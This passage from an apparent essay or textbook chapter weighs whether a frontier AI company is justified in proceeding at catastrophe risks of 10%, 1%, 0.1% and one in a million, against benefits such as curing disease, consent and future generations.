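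The best defence of a company building frontier AI is that somebody less careful would otherwise lead the race. The company can argue that staying near the front lets it publish safety research, set an example and influence legislators, and that everyone would be in slightly more danger if it left. The best case against it is that its leaders know about the danger, have no adequate plan for controlling it and stand to become very rich, while the people they endanger have not agreed to the risk. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

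The defence can succeed only if people with no stake in the company agree that its work lowers the total risk, and if the company is working seriously for a joint halt that it would obey. A company that accepts the 10% figure and goes ahead without meeting those conditions is morally reckless, even if it sincerely hopes to cure disease.

At a **1% risk** of catastrophe, the strongest argument for going ahead is that an end to most disease would easily outweigh the risk for people now alive. The strongest argument against is that the company may be able to avoid much of the danger. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, they should be willing to wait almost four years to remove a 1% risk. Newport also suggests that companies stop developing agents that have dangerous tools and work for long periods without supervision. He thinks this would cost the companies almost nothing,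 though he gives no figures. If he is right, only the extra benefits of those agents can justify their extra danger, as with Nathan Hall's skiing.

A 1% risk is justifiable if the benefits are likely and widely shared, and if no reasonable delay or safer design would remove most of the danger. Someone who also counts the interests of future generations would demand much more caution.

At a 0.1% risk, the eight million expected deaths are still an enormous harm, but the case for going ahead is much stronger than at 1%. If success would give people now alive very long lives, a delay of more than about seven weeks would leave them worse off. Opponents have to base their case on future generations, the lack of consent or precautions the company has neglected. Such precautions could be worthwhile even if they were expensive, because removing a 0.1% risk is worth $10,000 to each person at Jones's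 value for a life.

If the risk were **one in a million**, almost any serious medical benefit would justify it to people now alive, though a bet or a publicity stunt would not. Opponents could still point to future people, since the expected loss would be ten billion lives on Bostrom's cautious estimate. The company would mainly struggle to show that the risk was so low. LeCun's "less than 0.01%" would allow a risk nearly a hundred times larger, and, as with the colliders, the chance that the safety argument is flawed could matter more than the risk calculated from it.
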